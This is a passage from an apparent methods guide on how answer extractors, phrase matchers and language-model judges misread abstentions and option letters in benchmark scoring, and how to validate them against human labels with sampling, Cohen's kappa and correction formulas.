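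Wilcox and colleagues say that their test measures whether a model rejects an invalid set of options, not whether it would abstain on its own in open-ended work. FaithEval's unanswerable task lies between the two, because its prompt supplies the word "unknown" but offers no candidate answers. A score from one format does not reliably predict a score from another, even for the same model and questions.

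### How missed abstentions change the scores

Free-text benchmarks still depend on detecting abstentions from the wording of responses. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, 40 of them unanswerable, and abstains on 30 of the unanswerable questions and 6 of the 60 answerable ones. The phrase matcher detects 60% of the abstentions (its recall) and wrongly reports an abstention in 5% of the responses that give an answer (its false-alarm rate).

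On the unanswerable questions, the matcher finds 18 of the 30 abstentions and mislabels 0.5 of the 10 answers as abstentions. On the answerable questions, it finds 3.6 of the 6 abstentions and mislabels 2.7 of the 54 answers. The fractional counts are averages over many such sets of responses.

| Measure | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on 40 unanswerable questions | 75% | 46% |
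| False abstention on 60 answerable questions | 10% | 10.5% |
| Abstention F1 on all 100 questions | 78.9% | 57.1% |

The matcher greatly understates how well the model abstains. Its false-abstention rate on answerable questions is almost exactly right, but only because the 2.7 false matches nearly cancel the 2.4 missed abstentions. More than two-fifths of the false abstentions it reports are actually answers, and comparing its rate with the true rate would not reveal these errors.

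Errors in reading option letters can also change abstention metrics. The recall used to compute the F1 in the table covers only unanswerable questions. Wilcox and colleagues instead divide correct abstentions by the sum of correct abstentions and all wrong answers, including wrong answers to questions whose correct option was listed. If 9 of the 54 answers in the example are wrong, their metric is 30/(30 + 10 + 9), or 61%, compared with a recall of 75%. If the extractor also misread five correct answers as wrong, their metric would fall to 56%, even though the model's abstentions had not changed.

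Some scoring rules deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows one from school examinations and calls it negative marking. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer to a question with *n* options loses 1/(*n* − 1), so a random guess earns nothing on average.

A simpler rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. No answer to an unanswerable question can be correct, so the model in the example should score −10 for its 10 answers. But the matcher counts only 18.5 abstentions. If the script treats the other 21.5 responses as wrong, the score falls to −21.5.

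Under ordinary accuracy scoring, abstentions and wrong answers both earn 0, so the same mistakes would not affect the score on these questions. With the penalty, each missed abstention loses a full mark, and a penalty of two marks would turn −20 into −43. The milder rule in *Check The Scoreboard* would turn −3.3 into −7.2 on questions with four options. The heavier a benchmark's penalty for guessing, the more its scores depend on how well the parser detects abstentions.

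The loss also depends on how often a model abstains. When the same study applied negative marking to 31 models, GPT models rarely abstained and Command-R+ often did. A matcher that missed 40% of abstentions would hardly affect the GPT models' scores, but Command-R+ could lose many marks for abstaining, which the rule is supposed to protect.

A script can reduce the error from missed abstentions by deducting marks only when it has found an answer. In the example, the 12 missed abstentions contain no answer, so a reliable extractor would classify them as unreadable and they would score 0. The total would then be about −9.5, close to the true −10. An extractor that reads "I cannot tell" as option I would still score that abstention as an answer.

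### The same question with and without its answer

Adding answerable questions to a benchmark exposes a parser that labels every response an abstention, or a model that always declines to answer. The comparison between answerable and unanswerable questions is clearest when each question appears in two versions that differ only in whether the answer is available.

Zhang and colleagues score such pairs in two ways. The looser measure requires the model to answer when the context is sufficient and abstain when it isn't. The stricter one also requires the answer to be correct. If the model always abstains, or the parser reads every response as an abstention, the score is 0% on both measures because the answerable half of every pair fails.

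They found nearly this behaviour in a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had trained. In its training data, questions that required facts from several passages always came with insufficient contexts, while questions about a single passage always came with sufficient ones. On test questions that required several passages, the model abstained on 96.7% of insufficient contexts, but also on 95.6% of sufficient ones, and its strict paired accuracy was 0%. Another version, trained on both contexts for each question, abstained on only 81.9% of the insufficient contexts but got 61.0% of the pairs right. A test with only insufficient contexts would have wrongly ranked the first version above the second.

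Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge to label the responses, so a faulty judge could have produced the 0%. This is unlikely, because on questions about a single passage the judge classified most of the same model's responses as answers, including 83.2% of those to insufficient contexts. The model seems to have learned to decline one kind of question, whatever the context contained.

The image tests in *Dr. No* show a less extreme case. When Hasanov and colleagues instructed LLaVA to abstain if it couldn't answer, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 97.1% on questions that didn't fit their images, but fell from 76.3% to 63.0% on the matching answerable questions. The share of pairs in which it got both questions right barely changed, from 53.4% to 52.3%, so the instruction made the model more cautious without making it better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

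On ArcticAbstain, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions with no correct option, the highest rate of the eight models that Wilcox and colleagues tested. But it also abstained on 63.0% when the correct option was listed. At the other extreme, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on 1.5% without the correct option and 0.0% with it. Removing the correct option raised the abstention rate by 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

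Astra's 63.0% counts as false abstention under the benchmark's rules, but some of those abstentions may be sensible. When Astra chose a scientific option, in either version, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% to 38% for the other models. It may have declined to answer mostly where it would have been wrong. No expert reviewed the questions, so the answer key may also contain mistakes.

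Pairs also expose phrases that match for reasons unrelated to the context. Suppose a question asks which ship did not return to port, and the model repeats the question before answering. A matcher that searches for "not" will count the response as an abstention whether or not the passage names the ship. This looks like a correct abstention when the context is insufficient, but when the context is sufficient, a correct answer is miscounted as an abstention and the pair fails.

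If the matcher has the same recall and false-alarm rate on both versions, it shrinks the measured gap between their abstention rates, just as a letter parser with equal error rates shrinks the measured gap between two models. At the rates in the 100-question example, a true difference of 65 points falls to about 36, and a matcher that reports abstention for every answer shows no difference. Loosening the phrase list widens the measured gap only if it raises recall by more than false alarms, so a paired test removes the incentive to add words that match everything.

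The error rates may differ between the two versions. Models often explain what a passage lacks, so their answers are more likely to contain "not" when the context is insufficient. The matcher would then raise the reported abstention rate mainly on the unanswerable half, which could make the model look more sensitive to the context than it is.

A low paired score doesn't show whether the model or the parser is at fault. The quickest way to find out is to read some of the pairs where the parser reported two abstentions, starting with the responses to the sufficient contexts. If those responses contain answers, the parser is misreading them.

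## Language-model judges and trained extractors as replacements

Fixed rules cause scoring errors because they match only particular strings. A language model can use the whole response, so it may classify "It isn't stated" as an abstention without a phrase list. Evaluators can use one to extract the answer or to judge correctness or abstention. They can also train a small model to do either job with less compute.

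| Grader | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LLM extractor | question, options, response | an option, or "no answer" |
| LLM judge of correctness | question, reference answer, response | correct or incorrect |
| LLM judge of abstention | question, response | abstains or answers |
| Small trained extractor | question, options, response | an option, or "no answer" |
| Small trained classifier | question, reference answer, response | the probability that the response is correct |

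Suppose a model answers FaithEval's tree-branch question with "The branch floats because its timber is magnetized." The response contains no option letter, and its wording differs from option B, "Wood is magnetic". The evaluator can prompt an extractor with the question, the options and the response, and ask which option the response chose. The extractor returns B, and a program compares B with the answer key. A judge of correctness instead gets "Wood is magnetic" as the reference answer and decides whether the response means the same thing, so the program only averages the judge's verdicts.

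### Why an extractor should not see the answer key

An extractor given the answer key may favour the correct option when a response is ambiguous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses discuss two options without clearly choosing one, and one of the two is always correct. An extractor that always picks the correct option adds 5 percentage points to the model's accuracy. One that picks either option equally often adds 2.5 points, and one that returns "no answer" adds none. Lyu's language-model readers were not given the key, so they could not make this error.

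An extractor that can't see the answer key can still answer the question itself and return that answer instead of the one in the response. On a general knowledge test, this would usually raise scores. On FaithEval's counterfactual task it could lower them, because the extractor is likely to choose "Wood is buoyant" while the key is "Wood is magnetic". An evaluator can reduce the risk by showing the extractor only the options and the response, although some responses make little sense without the question.

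A judge of correctness needs the reference answer, so its instructions have to limit how it uses that answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instructed their judge to compare only the final answer with the reference, to ignore the reasoning before it, and not to rely on outside knowledge. The last instruction matters most for counterfactual items, where a judge that checked the facts would mark a faithful answer wrong.

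In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested methods of extracting multiple-choice answers against human judgment, using prompts with different format requirements. They found that traditional methods often underestimate models' performance, and that LLM extractors make systematic errors. Systematic errors are worse than occasional ones because they can affect one model's style of answering more than another's and don't average out over a larger benchmark.

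Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small extractor called *xFinder* on examples of the task. It reads the question, the response and the permitted answers. They report that the smallest version, with 500 million parameters, extracted the answer correctly 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.4% for the regular expressions in the best evaluation framework they tested. It still misread about one response in fifteen, which could distort a comparison between two models whose scores are a few points apart.

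Molfese and colleagues also describe a trade-off between format requirements, which make answers easier to extract, and free-form text, which helps models reason. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions about supplied passages. On SQuAD-v2, the 36 models they tested averaged 44.7% when told to reply with only a marked answer copied from the passage, 53.5% when they could reason first, and 62.0% with no format instruction. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several passages, the corresponding averages were 66.0%, 71.0% and 82.4%. Free-form answers have no marker for a parser to find, so a model has to grade them. Some of the gain may therefore come from more lenient grading of longer answers rather than better reading.

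### A small classifier for comparing answers

The classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef et al.) has 210 million parameters. It reads the question, the response and the reference answer together and returns a probability that the response is correct, rather than generating text. By default, a probability above 0.5 counts as correct.

The researchers trained it on about a million examples labelled by Nemotron-Super-v1.5, the language model whose labels they had used to measure parsing errors. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and a tenth of the examples was enough for multiple-choice questions. Grading a response takes about 200 milliseconds on a laptop processor. At that speed, FaithEval's 4,900 responses would take about 16 minutes, and the 208,324 prompts in the full aiXamine test set about 12 hours.

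The next table shows how often each of four graders agreed with Nemotron's labels, in percent. The fixed rules are the study's "Final answer:" parser and its comparison with the reference. Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3 14B are general-purpose models used as judges.

| Benchmark | In the classifier's training data | Fixed rules | Classifier | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | yes | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
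| GPQA | no | 68.0 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| SQuAD-v2 | yes | 72.3 | 89.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 75.6 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 86.3 |
| CoQA | no | 67.0 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| DROP | no | 77.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

The classifier was far more accurate than the fixed rules on all six benchmarks. Of the four that ask about a supplied passage, it beat both larger judges on the two included in its training data, but Gemma did better on the two that weren't. A new faithfulness benchmark won't be in the training data either, so an evaluator can't assume that the classifier will do as well on it as it did on SQuAD-v2.

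Its average agreement was 97.7% on multiple-choice questions and 89.2% on questions about passages. These figures compare it with Nemotron, not with people, who agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of a labelled sample. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for estimating agreement with people:

*A*ₕ = (2*ρ* − 1) · *A*ₛ + 1 − *ρ*,

where *A*ₛ is the classifier's agreement with Nemotron and *ρ* is Nemotron's agreement with people. With *ρ* = 0.975, it gives about 95% for multiple choice and 87% for passages. The formula assumes that the classifier agrees with Nemotron equally often whether Nemotron is right or wrong. If the classifier learned Nemotron's mistakes along with its correct labels, the true figures would be slightly lower.

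A small model trained for the task can judge more accurately than a much larger one. Qwen-3 0.6B matched Nemotron's labels on 50.2% of ARC-Challenge responses before training and on 98.1% after training on the classifier's examples. JudgeLM 33B, which was built for grading, reached 65.4%. For the general-purpose judges, writing out reasoning before the verdict didn't improve accuracy, and increasing model size beyond about 10 billion parameters improved it little.

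The classifier also depends on the format of its training examples. When trained on responses with a "Final answer:" line and tested on free-form ones, it agreed with Nemotron on 84.3% of passage questions, compared with 91.6% for a version trained on free-form responses. Leaving out the question lowered agreement on passage questions from 89.2% to 84.2% but made little difference on multiple choice.

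The classifier gives only one number, so on an answerable question it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a false abstention. An evaluator who needs both rates also needs a grader for abstention.

### Judges that label abstention

A judge of abstention has to decide whether a response gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which collects unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, uses a language model to make this decision. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and published their prompt and a comparison of its judgments with human labels.

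The AbstainEQA benchmark tests embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions about a building from what a robot's camera has recorded. It pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that call for abstention, as when a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet but the robot has never entered the bathroom. The evidence is images rather than a passage, but the judge reads ordinary text.

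The prompt instructs the judge to count a response as an abstention only if it gives no concrete answer. A best guess counts as an answer even if the model hedges, and so does a wrong answer. So "Probably carpooling, though the passage does not give 2009 figures" is an answer to the Dallas question, but FaithEval's non-strict list would count it as an abstention because it contains "not".

Wu and colleagues compared four judge models with human abstention labels.

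| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o was rarely wrong when it reported an abstention, but it missed 15% of the abstentions that people found. The study's main text gives only a correlation of 0.88 between GPT-4o's scores and human scores, which doesn't reveal these misses.

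The misses affect the benchmark's main result. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model tested, was scored as abstaining on 42.8% of the questions that called for it. If GPT-4o had the same error rates on Gemini's responses as in the check, the true rate would be about 48%. But the error rates probably vary with the respondent. Human participants scored 91.2% on the same measure, and GPT-4o could hardly have reported more than 85% if it had missed 15% of their abstentions.

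The prompt also includes the expected answer and an instruction to consider whether declining was justified. This mixes detecting an abstention with deciding whether it was appropriate. If the expected answer is "Wood" and the model declines, the judge may be less likely to label the response an abstention, which would leave some false abstentions uncounted. The judge may also mislabel a vague response as an abstention when the expected answer is "Sorry, I don't know". Wu and colleagues didn't test the judge without the expected answer, so the size of this effect is unknown. An evaluator can avoid it by hiding the expected answer from the judge and having a program check afterwards whether the question was answerable.

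### When a judge mistakes answers for refusals

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found a much higher error rate when they checked their judge. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The models had to reply with a number on a scale, and many declined. The judge's task was similar to detecting abstention in a faithfulness benchmark, although these models were refusing to answer survey questions rather than abstaining because a passage lacked a fact.

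The researchers detected refusals with a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and a judge, Gemma-3-4B, that read the whole response. Three people then reviewed 500 responses labelled as refusals. A majority found a substantive answer in 136 of them (27.2%), and all three agreed on 130 of those. In a typical case, the model wrote that it had no specific data and then added, "if I had to estimate, I would say 3." Other models declined to give a personal opinion and then offered a number as an illustration.

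To extend the check, Zahraei and colleagues used a rule-based screen that looks for such answers. It flagged 138 of the 500 responses (27.6%) as probable mistakes, and people confirmed 123 of them. It classified 345 as clear refusals, and people disputed none of those. Across all 218,901 refusal labels, the screen flagged 79,818 (36.5%). The difference between the two rates is too large to be chance if the 500 were a simple random sample. The sample may have underrepresented the models that hedge most.

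The researchers then counted the flagged responses as answers and recalculated their results, including the "safety tax", which is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Safety tax | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 26 models | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Models with a positive tax | 21 | 19 |
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |
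| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |

The average fell only slightly, but the conclusions about FANAR-1.9B and Aya-Expanse-8B changed a great deal. The drops for these two models are large enough to account for the whole fall in the average. FANAR had appeared to refuse sensitive questions far more often than harmless ones, but nearly all of that difference came from the judge misclassifying its long, hedged responses.

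The study's other main result, the "alignment veto", became stronger after the researchers excluded the flagged responses. When a model refuses a sensitive question, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers tend to match the human survey better than the answers it gives freely. The difference rose from 0.025 to 0.030, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the survey average, apparently because mislabelled answers had been weakening the effect.

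The correction covers only responses labelled as refusals. Nobody reviewed a comparable sample of the responses labelled as answers, so the number of missed refusals is unknown.

On FaithEval's unanswerable task, the same kind of error would raise scores. If 27.2% of the responses a judge labeled as abstentions were really answers, and the judge missed no real abstentions, a model with a measured accuracy of 40% would have a true accuracy of about 29%. GPT-4o's 95% precision on AbstainEQA suggests that a stronger judge with an explicit rule about hedged guesses can do much better than Gemma-3-4B, though the two studies used different questions and models.

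### Using rules first and a model when they fail

Most multiple-choice responses are easy to read, so an evaluator can run a simple parser on all of them and send only the ones it can't read to a language model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) graded multiple-choice and numerical questions this way in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the API and the chat website.

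Chat websites add formatting and citations that could cause parsing errors and create a false difference between website and API scores. The researchers therefore reduced the website responses to plain text and graded both sets with the same pipeline. It searched for the answer with a series of regular expressions and used GPT-4o-mini if they failed. The pipeline found an answer in 99.9% of responses, and API scores were 3.4 points higher on average.

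Human reviewers checked 1,280 graded items from the lowest-scoring runs and agreed with the extractor on 98.7%. For most benchmarks, they read every response in those runs that the pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable. Correct answers that the pipeline missed are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. If 1.3% of the responses marked wrong were right, a system with 15% marked wrong would gain only 0.2 points from correcting them. But the review mostly left out responses marked correct, so it provides little evidence of how often the pipeline gave credit for a misread letter.

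A model used only as a backup to parsing rules can't correct an answer that the rules misread, because it never receives that response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured this limit by running their classifier only when the parser found no "Final answer:" line.

| Questions | Fixed rules | Rules, then classifier | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
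| About a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |

On passage questions, the combination gained 2.2 points, compared with 16.2 for the classifier alone. Most of the errors occurred when the parser found the line but judged a correct answer wrong because its wording differed from the reference. The combination still needs only about a fifth as much computation as the classifier alone when the rules fail on 20% of responses.

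It is safer to choose which responses to send to the model by criteria that don't depend on the answer key, such as whether a response contains two different option letters, or both a letter and an abstention phrase. If an evaluator sends only the responses marked wrong, the second reading can restore credit for correct answers that were missed, but it can't remove credit that was given by mistake.

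### Removing the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, propose dropping the options. The model being tested answers in its own words, and a language model decides whether the answer matches a reference. The researchers found that models can often pick the correct option without seeing the question, by using clues in the options. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, matching by recent language models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, while multiple-choice scoring agreed poorly with the graders.

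Answer matching removes the problem of misread letters, and a model can no longer score 25% by guessing. But converting a multiple-choice benchmark to answer matching amounts to writing a new test. Some questions make sense only with their options, such as "Which of these statements is true?", and others have several good answers once the options are removed. The evaluator would have to rewrite or drop these questions and rerun every earlier model, because the old scores would no longer be comparable.

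Removing the answer options would also change what FaithEval's counterfactual task tests. The prompt now lists "Wood is buoyant" beside "Wood is magnetic", and the model has to choose the answer the passage supports over the familiar one. Without the options, the model might follow the passage more readily because the prompt would no longer include the familiar answer. It might also mention both explanations, and the judge would then have to decide which one was its answer.

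Answer matching could make grading less accurate. The *BERT-as-a-Judge* classifier disagreed with Nemotron on 2.3% of multiple-choice responses but 10.8% of responses to passage questions, where the answers are phrases rather than letters. A larger judge may narrow that difference, but it would require a model call for every response. If a benchmark's models already reply with a clear letter, answer matching would replace an exact comparison by a program with a model's judgment, which is sometimes wrong.

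## How to validate a parser

Regular expressions, phrase lists and language-model judges all misread some responses. To measure how often, an evaluator has to compare their output with human readings of the same responses. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) advise organisations that test chatbots for safety to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human annotations. In their own tests, where two chatbots responded in notably different ways, they found LLM judges the most effective at detecting refusals, but they give no error rates for those judges.

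### Rules and test responses

Before anyone labels a response, the evaluator has to write down how a person should read the difficult ones. For a benchmark like FaithEval, the rules might include these:

- A response that gives an answer with a caveat is an answer, whichever comes first.
- If a response changes its mind, its last stated choice counts.
- A response that discusses several options without choosing one is unreadable.
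- A response that offers a related fact, but doesn't present it as the answer, is an abstention.

Other benchmarks may need other rules. An evaluator who wants to measure caution, for example, might give hedged answers their own label.

A precise rule is easier to apply than a general one. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied how models respond to questions with no valid answer. They didn't count a response as an abstention if it gave a concrete answer in roughly its first 120 characters and then added an irrelevant caveat. They also had a rule for responses that collapse into repetition or gibberish, which can contain refusal words by accident.

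The evaluator can then turn every known misreading into a short test response with the reading a person would give it.

| Test response | Correct reading | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| A careful reading supports B | B | takes the article "A" as an option |
| The answer isB | B | needs a space before the letter |
| I'd go with E (on a five-option question) | E | looks only for A to D |
| It isn't stated | abstention | doesn't recognise contractions |
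| Notre Dame | answer | finds "not" inside a word |
| The result is 20. However, indexing out of range raises IndexError. | answer | counts a later caveat as an abstention |

The last response is an example from Du and Hu. A program can run hundreds of these tests in a second, so the evaluator can rerun them after every change to the parser to check whether an old mistake has returned.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

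Estimating a parser's error rate requires a sample of real responses. A simple random sample may contain very few responses of the rarer kinds, so it is better to sample separately from each combination of model, prompt and parser result. Four models, two prompts and three possible results (answer, abstention or unreadable) make 24 groups. Taking 25 responses from each gives 600, which one person can label in five hours at thirty seconds each.

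The sample has to include responses that the benchmark scored as correct, or it can't reveal undeserved credit. The check behind the corrected "safety tax" had a similar gap, because it checked only responses labeled as refusals and so couldn't reveal missed refusals.

An evaluator who samples flagged and unflagged responses separately has to weight the results by group size. Suppose a parser flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses as abstentions, and people label 200 responses from each group. They find 180 real abstentions in the flagged sample and 10 in the unflagged sample. Scaling these counts to the full groups gives about 900 abstentions that the parser found and 450 that it missed, so its recall is about 67%. Without weighting, the raw counts would give a recall of 180/190, or 95%, because they ignore that the unflagged group is nine times as large. The scaled counts also give the true abstention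 rate, about 1,350 in 10,000, or 13.5%.

Two people should label every response independently. They should see the question, the options and the response, but not the parser's output, the answer key or the model's name, since any of these could sway a close decision. They can then discuss their disagreements and settle on final labels, but they should keep the original labels so they can report how often they agreed.

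Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-RobustGym*, used a similar procedure to check the questions in a benchmark of hospital records. Two annotators independently judged 344 pairs of questions against four written criteria, recorded minor wording problems separately and resolved disagreements together. They found substantive faults in 27 pairs, or 7.85%. Every pair in the sample contained a question that two strong models had both failed, so the check was good at finding faults, but the 7.85% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. Similarly, an evaluator who labels only suspicious-looking responses can't use that sample to estimate the parser's error rate across all responses.

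Labelled responses stop being a fair test of a parser once the evaluator has used them to improve it. If the parser misreads 12 of 300 responses and the evaluator adds a pattern for each, the parser will read all 300 correctly but may still make similar mistakes on other responses. The usual solution is to use half of the labelled responses to fix the parser and keep the other half for the final measurement.

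### Agreement between the labellers

Two people can agree often simply because one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

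In an example with 100 responses, two labellers agree that 10 are abstentions and 84 are answers. They disagree on the other 6, with each labelling 3 as abstentions that the other calls answers, so their agreement is 94%. Each used "abstention" for 13% of the responses and "answer" for 87%, so their chance agreement is 0.13² + 0.87², or about 0.774. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774), or about 0.73. If abstentions and answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 94% would give a kappa of 0.88.

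Kappa also helps evaluate the parser itself. If the final labels contain 13 abstentions, a parser that never reports one agrees with the labels on 87% of the responses, but its kappa is zero. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters less for option letters, because two people choosing at random among four letters would agree only about a quarter of the time.

The annotators in the hospital-records study agreed on 338 of 344 pairs, or 98.3%. Since they judged most pairs valid, they would have agreed on about 84% to 87% by chance. If the discussion changed only the six disputed labels, kappa was between about 0.87 and 0.89, which is still high.

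A low kappa often means the labelling rules are unclear, and the remedy is to revise them and label the responses again. Disagreement also limits how finely anyone can compare parsers. If the labellers disagree on 6% of responses, a two-point difference between two parsers may depend on how they settled those cases.

Language models can label many more responses than people can. Goh and colleagues point to the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical method for deciding whether a model's labels can replace human ones.

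### What a sample can establish

A parser that makes no errors in a sample may still make some elsewhere. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in 200 random responses is (1 − *e*)²⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *e* is about 1.5%. An evaluator who finds none can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

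| Responses checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Recall needs its own calculation because it depends only on the responses that really abstain. If 15% of 200 sampled responses are abstentions, a parser that finds all 30 could still miss up to 9.5% of abstentions in general.

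The limits also apply to each model separately. If an evaluator checks 200 responses, 20 from each of ten models, and finds no errors for one model, that model's error rate could still be as high as 14%.

An evaluator who reports only one accuracy for all models together can miss a failure, even with a large sample. The counts below are invented and assume 200 responses from each of four models.

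| Model | Abstentions found | Abstentions missed | Answers called abstentions | Answers recognised | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 58 | 2 | 1 | 139 | 97% | 99% |
| Q | 49 | 1 | 2 | 148 | 98% | 99% |
| R | 57 | 3 | 1 | 139 | 95% | 99% |
| S | 16 | 44 | 2 | 138 | 27% | 99% |
| All | 180 | 50 | 6 | 564 | 78% | 99% |

The parser classifies 744 of the 800 responses (93%) correctly. But it misses nearly three-quarters of model S's abstentions, perhaps because S uses wording that isn't on the phrase list. Models P and S both abstain on 30% of their questions, but the parser reports 29.5% for P and 9% for S.

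### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows a parser's recall and specificity, simple algebra can correct the abstention rate it reports. With *q* for the measured rate, *t* for the true rate, *R* for recall and *S* for specificity, the earlier formula for the measured rate is

*q* = *R* · *t* + (1 − *S*) · (1 − *t*).

Multiplying out the last term and moving everything without *t* to the left gives *q* + *S* − 1 = *t* · (*R* + *S* − 1), and therefore

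*t* = (*q* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1).

Quan and colleagues tested a phrase matcher that flagged 28.5% of responses as refusals, with a recall of 56.4% and a specificity of 96.2%. The formula gives an estimated true refusal rate of (0.285 + 0.962 − 1)/(0.564 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.247/0.526, or about 47%.

People had also judged 47% of those responses to be refusals, but this agreement doesn't show that the correction works. The recall, the specificity and the 28.5% all come from the same 200 responses, so the corrected rate has to equal the rate that people found. The correction is useful only when an evaluator measures the error rates on a labelled sample and applies them to unlabelled responses.

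The correction assumes that the parser makes errors at the same rates in both sets. In the four-model example, overall recall is 78.3% and specificity is 98.9%. Applying these to each model's measured rate gives 37% for P and 10% for S, although both abstain on 30% of questions. The correction makes P's estimate worse and barely improves S's. Error rates should therefore be measured separately for each model, and for each prompt that changes how the model declines.

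The 56.4% recall is also uncertain because it comes from only 94 refusals, and its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 66%. If the matcher flagged 28.5% of a new batch of responses, the uncertainty in recall alone means the true abstention rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 58%. Dividing by 0.526 also nearly doubles any sampling error in the measured rate. If recall and specificity add up to 1, the parser flags abstentions and answers at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

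The same algebra corrects an accuracy based on option letters. If the parser marks as correct a share *s* of the correct responses and a share *f* of the incorrect ones, the true accuracy is (measured accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

### Three published checks

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, evaluated 31 models on 1,485 questions, collecting 46,035 responses. For multiple-choice questions, the extractor looked for a statement such as "The answer is (A)" or, failing that, the first isolated letter from A to D in the final sentence. If it found neither, it scored the response as wrong. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the extractor had read the answer correctly in 197 (98.5%). The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the extractor is very unlikely to have failed on as many as a tenth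 of all responses.

The check gives much weaker support to the study's main claim, that large models do worse than small ones on 7.7% of the questions because they write too much. An extractor that often misreads long responses could produce some of the same pattern. Only about 15 of 200 random responses would be answers to those questions, and only two to six of those 15 would come from large models. The low figure counts the four models in the study's list with at least 70 billion parameters, and the high figure counts the 11 mentioned in its text.

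Hakim doesn't report errors by model, dataset or prompt, and mentions no second labeller. A breakdown by prompt would be especially useful because the accuracy of four large models on these questions rose by 26.3 points when Hakim asked for brief responses. For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation, while the ordinary prompt didn't ask for a letter. Some of the gain may come from responses that were easier to parse. A breakdown by dataset could also reveal errors on CommonsenseQA, one of the five benchmarks. It has five options, but the rule for the final sentence, as described, can never return E.

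Du and Hu checked many more responses. They tested whether adding a vector to a model's internal activations would make it abstain or stop abstaining on questions such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. One of their datasets, built from SQuAD 2.0, asks about facts missing from a supplied passage. They first detected changes in behaviour with a list of words such as "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution", then audited 4,500 records, 500 for each combination of three models and three datasets. A language model helped label them, and the first author reviewed the uncertain cases.

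The audit recorded four false detections, or 0.09% of the records. The detector had flagged a change in 751 of the records, so about 0.5% of its detections were false. Three of the four were among its 43 detections for Qwen-14B on questions about passages, where 7% were false. Readers can see this concentration because Du and Hu published the counts for each model and dataset. But the labels had no category for a missed abstention, so the audit could not measure recall.

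The word list missed many abstentions in at least one group. Du and Hu later replaced it with a classifier that also accepts phrases such as "raises TypeError". In Mistral-7B's original responses to impossible coding questions, the word list found 14 abstentions and the classifier found 27. If all 27 are real and include the first 14, the word list's recall was about 52%. With the classifier, the measured effect of changing the activations fell from 71 points to 44.

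The new classifier also stopped counting answers with an added caveat as abstentions. Du and Hu attribute nine of the ten decreases they found when trying to make models abstain mainly to such responses. The audit had recorded almost no false detections, so its labelling rules had probably accepted answers with caveats as abstentions too. A larger sample would not have revealed that problem. Under the new labels, 17 of the 24 measured effects became smaller and five became larger. Those labels relied on a language model, and the first author did not read every response, so human labels haven't fully confirmed the revised figures either.

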